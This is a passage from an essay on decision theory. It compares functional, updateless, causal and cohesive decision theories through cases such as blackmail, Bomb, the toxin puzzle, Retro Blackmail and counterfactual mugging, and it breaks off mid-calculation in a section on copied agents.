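Philosophers had defended versions of the second premise long before FDT. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) argues that it is rational to become a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with people disposed to cooperate in return even when she could gain by cheating them. He held that if the disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. In a 1984 paper on nuclear deterrence, he likewise argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate when deterrence has failed.

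He later gave up the second conclusion. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he argues that an agent should carry out a plan only if she does better by carrying it out than she would have done if she had never adopted it. Keeping a promise usually passes this test, because the promise has already brought the agent something worth more than what she gives up by keeping it. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because it leaves her worse off than if she had never made the threat.

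A policy of refusing blackmail works like a threat, since it deters the blackmailer with the prospect of a loss for both sides. Applying the test to the earlier cases, with predictors who are right 99% of the time, gives these results:

| Situation | If she carries out the plan | Average if she had never had it | Carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home from the desert, owes the driver $1,000 | $999,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
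| Sees the million in the transparent box | $1,000,000 | $11,000 | Yes |
| Meant to refuse, but the blackmailer misjudged her | −100 | −9.9 | No |

Gauthier's later view therefore supports paying the driver but not refusing a blackmailer who has made his threat anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares list the 1994 paper among the forerunners of FDT, but FDT recommends refusing the blackmailer even after he has made the threat.

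Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends what he calls resolute choice. The usual illustration is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A "sophisticated" Ulysses predicts that he will give in, and has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute Ulysses decides to sail past and then does so, because that was his plan. McClennen argues on practical grounds that the resolute agent does better, because he needs no rope and can carry out plans that the sophisticated agent has to rule out because he expects to abandon them.

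Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some rest on the claim that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. Others are based on evaluating the agent's way of deliberating instead of her separate acts. On these arguments, if a way of deliberating is beneficial, it is rational for her to act as it directs, even against her present preferences.

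But a resolute agent has made a resolution, whereas the woman in the argument's conclusion may never have thought about blackmail before the letter came. To include her, a theory has to appeal to the plan she would have made, not one she actually made. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes how someone might arrive at such a theory. An agent who learns of the game in time would do well to bind herself to taking one box, so perhaps she would do well to bind herself in advance for every such game. She would then take one box blindly. One might then say that she should instead deliberately choose whatever acts successful agents are disposed to perform.

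Schwarz thinks this argument goes wrong at the last step. Someone who has truly bound herself merely carries out her plan at the boxes and makes no decision there. A rational agent might therefore end up taking one box, but he doesn't think she could rationally decide to.

### Parfit and the toxin puzzle

The second premise seems to have clear counterexamples. In Parfit's robbery case, it is rational for the man to take the drug, but this doesn't make his behaviour under its influence rational. The drug helps him because he will behave irrationally. Parfit used the term "rational irrationality" for cases where it is rational to make oneself act irrationally.

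Defenders of the premise can reply that the drugged man isn't reasoning at all, unlike someone who coolly refuses to pay. Parfit gives a closer case, in which two transparent people share a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The victim can escape only by becoming a threat-ignorer, visibly immune to threats. Making this change is rational for him, since it will almost certainly end his slavery.

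Now suppose the man with the bomb forgets himself and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and they both die. Gauthier's earlier view implies that the refusal is rational. Parfit thinks this is absurd, and he returned to the example in "Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality" (2001), an essay written for a volume on Gauthier. The threat-ignorer is sane and may have reasoned carefully about why threats should be ignored. On Parfit's view, his argument is mistaken, although it was in his interest to believe it.

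Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) raises a different difficulty. An eccentric billionaire offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scan detects the intention, the billionaire will pay her in the morning, several hours before she is due to drink. She keeps the money whether or not she drinks. She may not use hypnosis or arrange any penalty for failing to drink.

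Tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink the toxin, because she will either have the money by then or not, and drinking will only make her ill. If she knows this tonight, she can't sincerely intend to drink. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on reasons for doing the act, and that a reward for having the intention can't take their place.

Gauthier and McClennen think that she can intend to drink, and that she should then drink. If a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, this plan is worth $990,000 to her, and she would get nothing without it. A person who believes the second premise can therefore win the money, but not one who believes that drinking would be irrational. This makes the premise profitable to believe, but it doesn't show that the premise is true, since Parfit's traveller could also have benefited from a hypnotist who gave him a false belief about promises.

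The disagreement matters in practice because an agent who is sure that it will be irrational to refuse the blackmailer can't protect herself just by resolving to refuse. She has to find a binding device or change what she wants.

### Do refusers end up better off?

Schwarz makes the causal theorist's objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a published version of his referee's report on the FDT paper. Suppose $1 will buy off a blackmailer who could ruin you, and you will never be in such a position again. Schwarz says you should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom receive threats, but he asks how that is relevant to someone who has already received one, since not being blackmailed "isn't on the table" for them.

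Defenders of FDT answer that refusers do better, but this depends on which people are compared. If 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse play the game with the 99% accurate forecaster, he threatens 990 of the payers and 10 of the refusers. The payers lose 9,900 in total and the refusers lose 1,000, so refusers do much better as a group. Among the people he threatens, however, each payer loses 10 and each refuser loses 100.

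The second comparison, which counts only people who have received the letter, was misleading in XOR Blackmail. It is fairer in ordinary blackmail, where the payment stops the blackmailer from publishing.

A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that if the forecaster is infallible, a refuser can never face the choice, so the refuser who suffers cannot exist. Schwarz replied that he had fallible forecasters in mind. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a whole population, but he thinks a better test is which theory gives better results in a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

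The group average also depends on which predictors are around. In Newcomb's Revenge, a case from Schwarz's post on binding, the demon puts a million in the opaque box if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, and leaves it empty otherwise. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, and the million goes to those who would have taken both in the original problem. Suppose both demons are 99% accurate and an agent will meet one of them. Being a one-boxer then gives the agent the higher expected payoff only if her chance of meeting the original demon is above about 50.03%.

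Yudkowsky and Soares would call the Revenge unfair, because the outcome depends on what the agent would do in some other problem. Schwarz sees no important difference, since both demons reward a disposition. Another commenter makes what seems a better reply, that people who reward the trustworthy are common in ordinary life, while demons like the one in the Revenge are rare. Schwarz answers that people also care about their integrity, their reputation and one another, so these encounters may not be Newcomb problems.

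Even if refusers always did better as a group, this would only establish the first premise, that refusing is a good disposition to have. The conclusion that the woman with the letter should refuse also depends on the second premise.

Schwarz suggests that changing what people want is another way to make blackmailers avoid them. If the target's pride makes giving in worse for her by more than 90, she would rather lose 100 than pay 10, so refusing is rational under CDT. A forecaster will leave her alone, as he would an FDT agent. If he misjudges her, she still loses 100, but she is doing what she most wants to do.

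### The Bomb case

The best-known test of the second premise is *Bomb*, a case the philosopher Will MacAskill devised in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it, she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs her $100.

A predictor who died long ago forecast whether the agent would take the left box or the right one. If the predictor forecast "right", she put a bomb in the left box. Otherwise she put nothing in it. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she forecast "right" and so put in the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe. The agent has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

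CDT and EDT recommend going right and paying the $100. FDT recommends going left, because if her decision procedure chose left, the predictor would almost certainly have forecast it, the left box would be empty, and she could take it without paying.

Suppose first that she could choose her policy before the predictor forecast what she would do if she saw a bomb.

| What she would do on seeing a bomb | The forecast is correct | The forecast is mistaken |
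|---|---|---|
| Go left | No bomb, she loses nothing | Bomb, she burns to death |
| Go right | Bomb, she pays $100 | No bomb, she takes the left box free |

Write L for the sum of money that would be as bad to lose as her life. A policy of going left costs L × 10⁻²⁴ on average, and a policy of going right costs almost exactly $100. Going left is the better policy when

L × 10⁻²⁴ < 100

which means that L must be less than 10²⁶ dollars. That is roughly a trillion times what the whole world produces in a year, and people regularly accept much greater risks of death to save much less than $100. If she valued her life at $10 million, going left would still be the better policy with a predictor who made one mistake in every 200,000 forecasts. So nearly everyone should accept the first premise here, except people who hold that no sum of money could justify any risk of death, however small.

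But the agent in the story can see the bomb. If her policy is to go left, she now has to set herself on fire to save $100, even though she knows exactly what is in both boxes and there is nobody left to impress or deter. MacAskill thinks this is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. FDT violates this principle. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle for near-certainty would do just as well.

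Seeing the bomb also gives the agent evidence about what she will do. Suppose she was 99.9999% sure beforehand that she would go left. The predictor hardly ever puts a bomb in front of people who would go left, so after seeing it she should lower that probability to about one in a billion billion. She will very probably abandon her resolve to go left, and the predictor very probably foresaw this.

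### How defenders of FDT reply

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that FDT recommends that she go left, and argues that this is correct because people who would go left almost never meet the bomb. It quotes Vaniver, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, who compares the objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed, instead of judging them by what they knew when they boarded.

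The comparison leaves out what makes Bomb hard, which is that the agent still has her choice to make. The passengers chose before the crash, and nobody thinks their choice became irrational afterwards. The agent in Bomb is more like a passenger at the gate who has learned for certain that this plane will crash, and who boards because flying is a good policy.

Vaniver has a better example in which the agent also chooses late. A good predictor offers her a bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $2 or loses $1. He will pay her winnings only if he predicts that she would pay him if she lost. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and a policy of not paying is worth nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep her dollar if she loses, so she could never have made money from such bets. On a strict reading, Gauthier's later test also doesn't require her to pay after losing,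 since she would have been $1 better off if she had never planned to pay.

Many people feel that the loser of a bet should pay, even if no one can enforce it. But part of that feeling may come from the belief that people should keep their word, which is relevant to Vaniver's bet but not to Bomb.

In comments on MacAskill's essay, the decision theorist Abram Demski defends the standard behind this example. He would judge an agent by how well her policy can be expected to do before anything has happened, given the probabilities that define the problem. By that standard, going left is a bet she wins with odds of a trillion trillion to one, and someone who objects when she sees the bomb is like a gambler who complains after losing a very good bet. He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents get into it.

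MacAskill anticipates this with an example about sandwiches. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado, but tasted both and preferred hummus. If she must judge by her earlier expectations, it seems she should still order avocado. Demski answers that, even judged by her earlier probabilities, her best policy is to order whichever she turns out to like, because a policy can respond to what she learns. Choosing by policy differs from ordinary choice only where what she would do in one situation affects how she fares in another, as with the predictor's forecast. This answers the sandwich example, but it doesn't explain why someone who can see the bomb should care about her earlier probabilities.

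Other defenders use the fact that MacAskill's predictor ran a simulation of the agent. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, then the woman looking at it can't tell whether she is real or simulated. By going left, she might be saving the real woman $100 without harming anyone. A commenter more familiar with UDT points out that this argument works only if she cares about the real woman. If she is selfish, she can reason that her choice doesn't matter to her if she is simulated, and that going left will kill her if she is real, so she should go right.

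Someone objected that even this selfish agent would have wanted to bind herself, before opening her eyes, to go left. The same commenter imagined her answering that she had made no binding commitment, and wrote that he was "not sure how to reply to that". Her answer denies the second premise.

The simulation is easy to remove from the story. One commenter generally sympathetic to FDT says the agent should go right if the predictor used a method other than simulation.

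Several defenders also object that Guaranteed Payoffs implies the hitchhiker should not pay the driver once he is home, because he then knows exactly what he will gain or lose. Anyone who thinks he should pay must therefore reject the principle, but they can still refuse to go left in Bomb. The hitchhiker's plan has already saved his life when he has to pay, while the agent in Bomb would be dying for a plan that has brought her nothing. Gauthier's later test separates the two cases for this reason.

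### Commitment as loyalty

In July 2026 Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposed a way to keep FDT's recommendations without calling them rational. LessWrong is the online forum where much of the work on FDT and UDT appeared. Schmied says everyone agrees that it would be good to bind oneself against blackmail before it happens. He concludes that people should make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. He calls this the great commitment and describes it as "tautologically good".

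An agent who has made a good commitment pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer. She may think she is acting irrationally when she does so, but she is being loyal to her past self. On this view, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how people should bind their future selves to act irrationally.

Schmied rewrites Bomb so that the prediction is clearly about what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. He also replaces the $100 fee for taking the right box, which would hardly matter to the last person alive, with several hours of cleaning up glitter. His agent weeps, rages at the predictor and reaches for the right box, but finds that she can't take it. She takes the left box because she could not live with having betrayed herself.

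This makes it easier to imagine a real person going left, but it also changes what she wants. If she cares more about loyalty than about her life, then she most prefers going left, and CDT recommends it too. She is like Schwarz's proud target, who refuses to pay because she would hate to give in.

Schmied's position also leaves the argument's conclusion unsupported. He gives people a reason to make the great commitment today, but a woman who never made it and already has the letter gets no reason to refuse, because she has no past commitment to be loyal to. Commitment theory matches FDT only for people who have made the commitment, so it amounts to advice to act on the first premise while there is still time.

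Even people who do make the commitment face difficulties. If the predictor in Bomb died before the agent committed, committing to go left did nothing to keep the bomb out of the box. By causal reasoning, she would have done better to commit to looking first and going right only if there was a bomb. Schmied thinks this rarely matters to people, because hardly anyone has predicted them in enough detail. That is true of ordinary life, but in Bomb the agent has been predicted in detail.

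It is also unclear whether people can make such a commitment just by deciding to. Schmied compares it to telling oneself at night to get up early, which often works. But someone who gets up early usually still has a reason to in the morning. The agent in Bomb is more like the person who must intend to drink the toxin. Schmied agrees that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment when her life was at stake.

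"Whatever it would have been good to precommit to" is also vague. A reader asked whether he had just bound himself to demand $9 out of every $10 when bargaining over a split. Schmied thinks commitment theory is the study of such questions, and reinterprets much of the technical work on UDT as attempts to answer them.

In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, objected that Schmied concedes too much. "Rational" is one of the main words people use for what they ought to do. Dai doesn't want to concede that people should make their future selves irrational until someone has ruled out a more elegant account, on which an agent does what is rational at every moment. He also worries that the concession may make people easier to persuade now but will cause more confusion later, unless they can easily take it back.

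Schmied replied that he meant the idea partly to start conversations, and that one could also say rationality has two sides, one for choices and one for commitments. Commitment theory isn't his final view. He told another reader that he thinks FDT's defenders are right to call the apparently irrational act correct, but explain it badly. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that includes the post, he argues that their view depends on certain metaphysical claims and that those claims are true.

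### Global causal decision theory

MacAskill offers a different compromise, which applies the word "rational" to acts and dispositions separately. On *global* expected utility theory, the right act, disposition, rule or character is the one of its kind with the highest expected utility. In the causal version of the theory, the woman with the blackmailer's letter should pay, because paying has the best consequences now. She should also be the sort of person who refuses, if being that sort of person has better consequences overall.

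MacAskill dislikes Parfit's term for this, "rational irrationality", because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational. In his view, the act of refusing is irrational but results from a rational disposition. He compares this to chess, where the standard for winning is checkmate, but rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early help people win. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for the best procedure to follow, whereas CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right, so he finds it odd to treat the two projects as rivals.

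Schmied finds global CDT less attractive than FDT because it replaces the single idea of acting as one would have precommitted to act with separate verdicts on many things. He also thinks global CDT fails in situations that an agent could not have anticipated when she formed her dispositions.

Demski accepts the distinction between acts and procedures but denies that it settles anything. CDT would often recommend FDT over itself as the procedure for an agent who will face predictors, while FDT would recommend itself. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best acts, so a theory that ranks acts one way and procedures another must be mistaken somewhere.

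A causal theorist can reply with Parfit's robbery case. Under CDT, it is rational for the father to take the drug, but not everything he does under its influence has to be rational.

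## Writing the rule down: from which standpoint, and over which options?

The simplest way to turn the ideal precommitment into a rule is to have the agent do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. The forum post *Why isn't the following decision theory optimal?* proposes such a rule, with the working title Nameless Decision Theory. In its first version, an agent makes the decision that a CDT agent would have wanted to precommit to if he had known beforehand that he would be in his present situation.

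A reader objected that such an agent would give in to blackmail. Suppose the target in the 10/100 game had known for certain that the blackmailer would threaten her. A commitment to refuse then couldn't have deterred him, and she would have lost 100 instead of 10. She would have wished to commit to paying, so she pays.

The post repairs the rule by changing a few words. The agent now does what a CDT agent would have committed to if he had considered the present situation only as a possibility and could bind himself without penalty. At that point, the target doesn't yet know whether a threat will come, and her commitment affects the chance of one. If the forecaster is 99% accurate, she would have committed to refusing, so she refuses even after the letter arrives.

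Another reader worried that the rule is circular, because a target who pays will wish she had committed to refusing. A target who refuses after a threat may also wish she had committed to paying. The circularity disappears if the rule names one standpoint from which she judges every commitment, whatever she later wishes.

### The formula and what it leaves open

To state the rule exactly, let w be a full description of everything that doesn't depend on the agent's policy, such as whether her house has termites or whether a forecaster is about to make a mistake. Let P₀(w) be her credence in w at the chosen standpoint, and let U(w, π) be the utility of what happens in w if her policy is π. The value of a policy is

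V(π) = Σ P₀(w) × U(w, π)

She finds the policy with the highest value and does what it prescribes for her situation. Her observations determine which part of the policy applies, but they never change the weights P₀(w).

Predictions come in through U(w, π). In the blackmail game, w is either a correct forecast or a mistaken one:

V(pay) = 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 0 = −9.9

V(refuse) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−100) = −1

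A blackmailer who forecasts correctly threatens only people whose policy is to pay, so paying and refusing lead to different results for the same w. In Death in Damascus, with an infallible Death and a $1 fare, V(stay) is $0 and V(flee) is −$1, so the traveller stays.

To get an answer from the formula, we have to specify a standpoint, a list of policies, how predictions vary with the policy, and how to break ties. The traveller's case shows how much the answer depends on what we specify.

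| What one supplies | What the traveller should do |
|---|---|
| A standpoint before Death writes his entry, two cities, a $1 fare | Stay |
| The same, with a free fair coin that Death can't predict | Follow the coin, which is worth $499.50 |
| The same two cities, with no fare and no coin | Whatever the tie-breaker says, since both are worth $0 |
| Two cities and a $1 fare, but a forecast that doesn't vary with her policy | Flee if she is more than 50.05% confident that Death will be in Damascus, stay if she is less confident |

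How a prediction varies with a policy is a separate and hard question. For most of what follows, we need only assume that the predictor responds to the policy the agent actually has.

The list of policies must also be chosen carefully, because some policies can make a problem contradictory. Suppose that in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts in the million if and only if he forecasts that the agent will take one box. An agent could then resolve to take both boxes if she sees the million and one box if she doesn't, which would make his forecast wrong either way. As Meacham (2010) presents it in *Binding and Its Consequences*, Gibbard and Harper's version excludes such agents from the game. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* keeps them in by having the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing the million. He correctly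 forecasts that this agent would take both boxes, so he leaves the million out, and she takes only the empty box.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham's paper contains a formula of the same kind. He was replying to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who in 2004 had described agents who do badly because they can't bind themselves. Some of these cases involve no predictor. In Satan's Apple, one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, starting with a half, then a quarter, then an eighth. He offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10.

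Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so Eve does better by taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that decision theory is not at fault here, and that the case only shows how useful it is to be able to bind oneself. Meacham answers that this amounts to saying Eve would have been all right in some other situation. Other decision rules would have kept her in Eden without any binding, and his *cohesive decision theory* is one of them. It evaluates a strategy S by its cohesive expected utility:

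CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

A strategy here assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Her initial utilities are given by iu, and ic(w : S) is her initial credence in the world w on the supposition that she follows S. One can read "on the supposition" evidentially or causally, so the theory has two versions. In both, the agent does what the best strategy prescribes for the problem she faces. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, she needs no willpower and no earlier plan.

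In Meacham's formula, the probability of a world varies with the strategy, whereas in V(π) the probabilities are fixed and the outcomes vary with the strategy. Both give the same result in the blackmail game.

Satan's Apple also reveals a gap in any rule that requires the best policy, because Eve has no best policy. Taking the first 101 pieces is better than taking the first 100, taking 102 is better still, and so on without end. Meacham therefore permits any option whose value is close enough to the upper limit.

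This leaves Eve with many permitted strategies, and she has to keep to one of them. Some permitted strategy includes taking the hundredth piece Satan offers her, and the same is true of every later piece. If she checks only that each act belongs to some permitted strategy, she will eat the whole apple. Meacham acknowledges that his theory only permits Eve to stop, while McClennen's requires her to stop once she has planned to.

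Ties cause similar trouble in a version of Death in Damascus published by Reed Richter in 1986. The traveller starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, five hours before nightfall. Jackals will eat anyone still in the desert after dark. A CDT agent sets out for one city, grows more confident that Death is waiting there, and turns back towards the other. She walks back and forth like this for four hours, until she has just enough time to reach the nearer city.

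The two best policies, walking straight to Damascus and walking straight to Aleppo, are equally good. If she chooses between them again at every step, she may still wander. She needs a tie-breaker that gives the same answer each time, such as always taking whichever of the best policies comes first on a fixed list. The algorithm for updateless decision theory in Soares and Fallenstein similarly searches through policies in a fixed order.

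The list of policies can also include some that the agent won't carry out. One of Meacham's examples is an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar if she stayed sober, but expects to drink if she goes. Suppose a sober evening there is worth 10 to her, a drunken one −50 and staying home 0, and she has an 80% chance of drinking if she goes. The expected value of going is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −38. Cohesive decision theory still recommends going, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Meacham lists this among the theory's counterintuitive results.

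Striking out every policy she is unlikely to follow would remove too much. If a blackmailer's target is sure she would panic and pay, refusing would no longer be among her options, even though the rule was meant to recommend it. To handle both cases, the theory would have to distinguish acts an agent can't perform from acts she merely won't perform, and the formula provides no way to do that.

### Fisher, Spohn and Dai

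Schwarz groups Meacham's theory with FDT and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", on which agents choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to perform. Schwarz describes Wolfgang Spohn as holding that people should bind themselves to taking one box even if they have no reason to expect a predictor. That proposal is closer to ordinary precommitment, because the agent does something now that fixes her later choice.

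Which agents do well depends on which problems they face. In Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, a demon rewards anyone who would take both boxes in the original problem, so one-boxers do worse. V(π) can account for both demons, because a policy for the original problem also affects what the agent gets in the Revenge. But P₀ must then include the probability of her meeting each demon. The description of her current problem doesn't give these probabilities, and two agents who disagree about them could both apply the rule correctly and choose differently.

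Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in a 2009 forum post. His agent is a program that has a prior over ways the world might be and preferences about what happens in them. When it receives an input, it chooses the output that would lead to the best results overall, without using the input as evidence about which world it is in.

In this original version, the agent chose an output only for the input it had received. Dai found a case where that isn't enough. Someone copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy must pick A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if they pick differently and nothing if they pick the same. Copy 1 must decide whether A or B is the better answer to "you are number 1", but that depends on what copy 2 picks, and copy 2 has the same problem. With this reasoning, they could both pick A.

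In 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy, which gives an output for every possible input. The policy "number 1 picks A and number 2 picks B" earns each copy $10, and so does the reverse policy. Because the copies run the same program, they will break this tie in the same way. Each then looks up its own number and picks the letter the policy assigns to it. If they broke the tie with separate coin flips, they would pick the same letter half the time, and the average payoff would fall to $5.

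Soares and Fallenstein say two ideas lie behind UDT. The first is policy selection, which they trace to Gauthier's 1994 paper. The second, which they say Yudkowsky and Spohn discovered independently, is that the agent should treat its choice as the output of its algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs. They devised Retro Blackmail to show why policy selection is not enough without the second idea.

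### Retro Blackmail and agents that rewrite themselves

One might hope to avoid the problem by letting a CDT agent improve itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent that can rewrite its own program and knows someone is about to copy it. It will then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

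Before the copying, the agent reasons that its copy will inherit any change it makes to itself. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2, and if it stays as it is, both will defect and it will get 1. So CDT recommends that it stop following CDT. But if its first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, CDT recommends no change, because the copy's program is now physically separate and defecting gets the agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the copy does. The agent wants the same things at both times, and only what it can affect has changed.

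In general, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t will become one that always does what would have been best by a causal calculation made at t. LessWrong users call this successor "Son of CDT". It does well against predictors who first examine it after t, but its new program gains it nothing against predictors whose information dates from before t.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher from Counterfactual Blackmail can make the same threat, that his virus will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. This time he has only the agent's original source code. After he gets the code, but before he decides whether to make the threat, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay. He knows this, and uses the code to predict whether the agent will do it.

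The agent would be better off being the kind that takes the chance to rewrite itself, because the blackmailer would foresee the refusal and leave it alone. But according to CDT, rewriting itself now can't affect what he reads in the old code. If he is going to deploy the virus, the new program will lose the agent $150 million instead of $100 million. If he isn't, the new program makes no difference. The change therefore has no benefit and costs p × $50 million on average, where p is the probability that he deploys the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of being blackmailed would pay $49 million to prevent the change.

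An earlier chance to rewrite itself doesn't help the agent. Even before the researcher steals the code, the agent can see that he will read its original version, which no later decision can alter. A version of CDT that chooses whole policies has the same problem if it judges them from any moment after the agent began to exist. It refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail but pays in Retro Blackmail.

Meacham describes a similar case in which the predictor fills the boxes before the agent is born. A CDT agent who could bind herself at any time in her life would still take both boxes. The causal version of cohesive decision theory gives the same advice if her initial credences are those she had when she came into existence. The evidential version recommends taking one box, because following a one-boxing strategy is evidence that the predictor expected her to. By the same reasoning, it recommends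 that the artificial agent in Retro Blackmail refuse.

A reader raised Retro Blackmail as an objection to Nameless Decision Theory. The author at first thought the rule could handle it, because his agent acts as if it had bound itself before the researcher got the code. After a reply that a CDT agent wouldn't have bound itself even then, he moved the standpoint back to before the universe began. The agent should now do what a CDT agent would have committed to at that point if it had "magically" had the chance.

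From that standpoint, the choice of a policy comes before the original code and can influence it. If the agent chooses a policy of refusing, the code will lead it to refuse, so the researcher stays away and the agent loses nothing. The rule still refers only to causes. The question of how predictions depend on policies includes whether an imaginary choice before the universe began can account for every kind of dependence between them.

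### Counterfactual mugging

An earlier standpoint protects the agent against earlier predictions, but it also requires her to set aside more of what she knows. In Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* (LessWrong, 2009), this can cost her $100. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks her for the $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he forecasts that she would have paid after tails. He tells her all this only after the coin has landed tails.

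If he is infallible, the values from a standpoint before the toss are

V(pay) = 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

V(refuse) = $0

Before the toss, she would have paid up to $4,950 for a device that bound her to pay. After the toss, a UDT agent pays the $100, but CDT and EDT both recommend that she keep it, because she knows the coin landed tails and nobody will give her anything.

Paying the mugger is harder to accept than paying Parfit's driver, who has already saved the traveller's life. The person who pays the mugger has received nothing and never will, because she would have received money only if the coin had landed the other way. Vaniver's bet has the same structure, except that the agent hears the offer before the toss and can feel she has agreed to something.

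It is less clear which standpoint to use if the predictor relies on mathematics instead of a coin. Suppose he asks for $100 because the hundredth digit of π is odd, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been even. An agent who hasn't worked out the digit gives each possibility 50%, and from that standpoint a policy of paying is again worth $4,950. But an even digit was never possible in the way that heads was. Schmied uses a case of this kind against global CDT, which evaluates dispositions as well as acts. Once the agent knows the digit, even the best disposition could not have brought her the money, so global CDT gives her no reason to pay.

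The formula recommends paying only if it is applied from a standpoint where she understands the offer and knows enough arithmetic to evaluate it, but doesn't know the digit. She may never have been in that position. If the predictor had picked the third decimal place of π, she might have known it since school, long before she heard of him. The rule's recommendation would then depend on what she would have committed to in a state of mind she has never had.

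One could let her forget any mathematical fact on which a predictor bases an offer, but this goes too far. Write p for the credence that the standpoint gives to the outcome in which he would have paid her. Paying is the better policy when

p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 100

so p only has to exceed 100/10,100, or about 1%. Suppose he says that he would have paid her if 7 had been an even number. If the standpoint gives even a 2% credence to that, she should hand over $100. It is hard to say what else someone who was unsure whether 7 is even would believe, or why anyone should take her advice.

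### Which early credences?

Meacham considers three ways to understand the initial credences in his formula. They could be the first credences the agent ever had, but he finds it arbitrary to give these so much authority. He prefers her *ur-prior*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion that they might be the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

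If she can't say what her ur-prior is, she can use a second formula in Meacham's paper. She lists the sets of initial credences she might have had, calculates each strategy's value under each set, and averages the results, weighting each by how likely she thinks that set is to be the right one. This formula uses her present utilities instead of her initial ones.

Neither formula specifies what the ur-prior should be. Objective Bayesians think only one set of credences is rational for someone with no evidence, while subjective Bayesians think many are. On the subjective view, two agents with the same evidence and desires could have different ideal precommitments. The ur-prior also mustn't include the facts the agent is supposed to set aside. Meacham notes that if her initial credences include what is in the boxes, even the evidential version recommends taking both.

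Even a policy chosen from a very early standpoint can respond to what she learns later, so it doesn't generally tie her to the opinions of someone who knew nothing. Demski makes the same point in reply to the sandwich example. Her early credences matter only in cases like counterfactual mugging, where the probability she once gave to heads still determines whether she pays after tails.

### Before she knew who she was

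Moving the standpoint back can also change what the agent is trying to achieve. A reader of the Nameless Decision Theory post gave the example of someone who cares more about herself than about her copies. After being copied, she would pay $1 for a cookie for herself but not for one for her copy.

For example, suppose one of two copies has a button that costs her $1 and gives the other copy something worth $3. A selfish agent who knows she has the button won't press it. But before the copying, she didn't know which copy she would be. If she gave each an even chance, she would have valued a commitment to press at 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1. So an agent who acts as she would have committed to act before the copying presses the button, and gives up her preference for herself over her copy.

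Oddly, whether she may be selfish now depends on the date of the standpoint. Under a rule of doing what she would have committed to yesterday, she may be selfish if the copying took place two days ago, but not if it took place this morning. If the standpoint comes before she knew which person she would be, ordinary selfishness is ruled out too. The reader compared this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society.

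This has a surprising effect on blackmail. In the 10/100 game, the target loses 10 by paying and the blackmailer gains 20. Suppose that their utilities are on the same scale, that the forecaster is 99% accurate, and that the agent has an even chance of being either of them. Then

V(targets pay) = 0.99 × (20 − 10)/2 = 4.95

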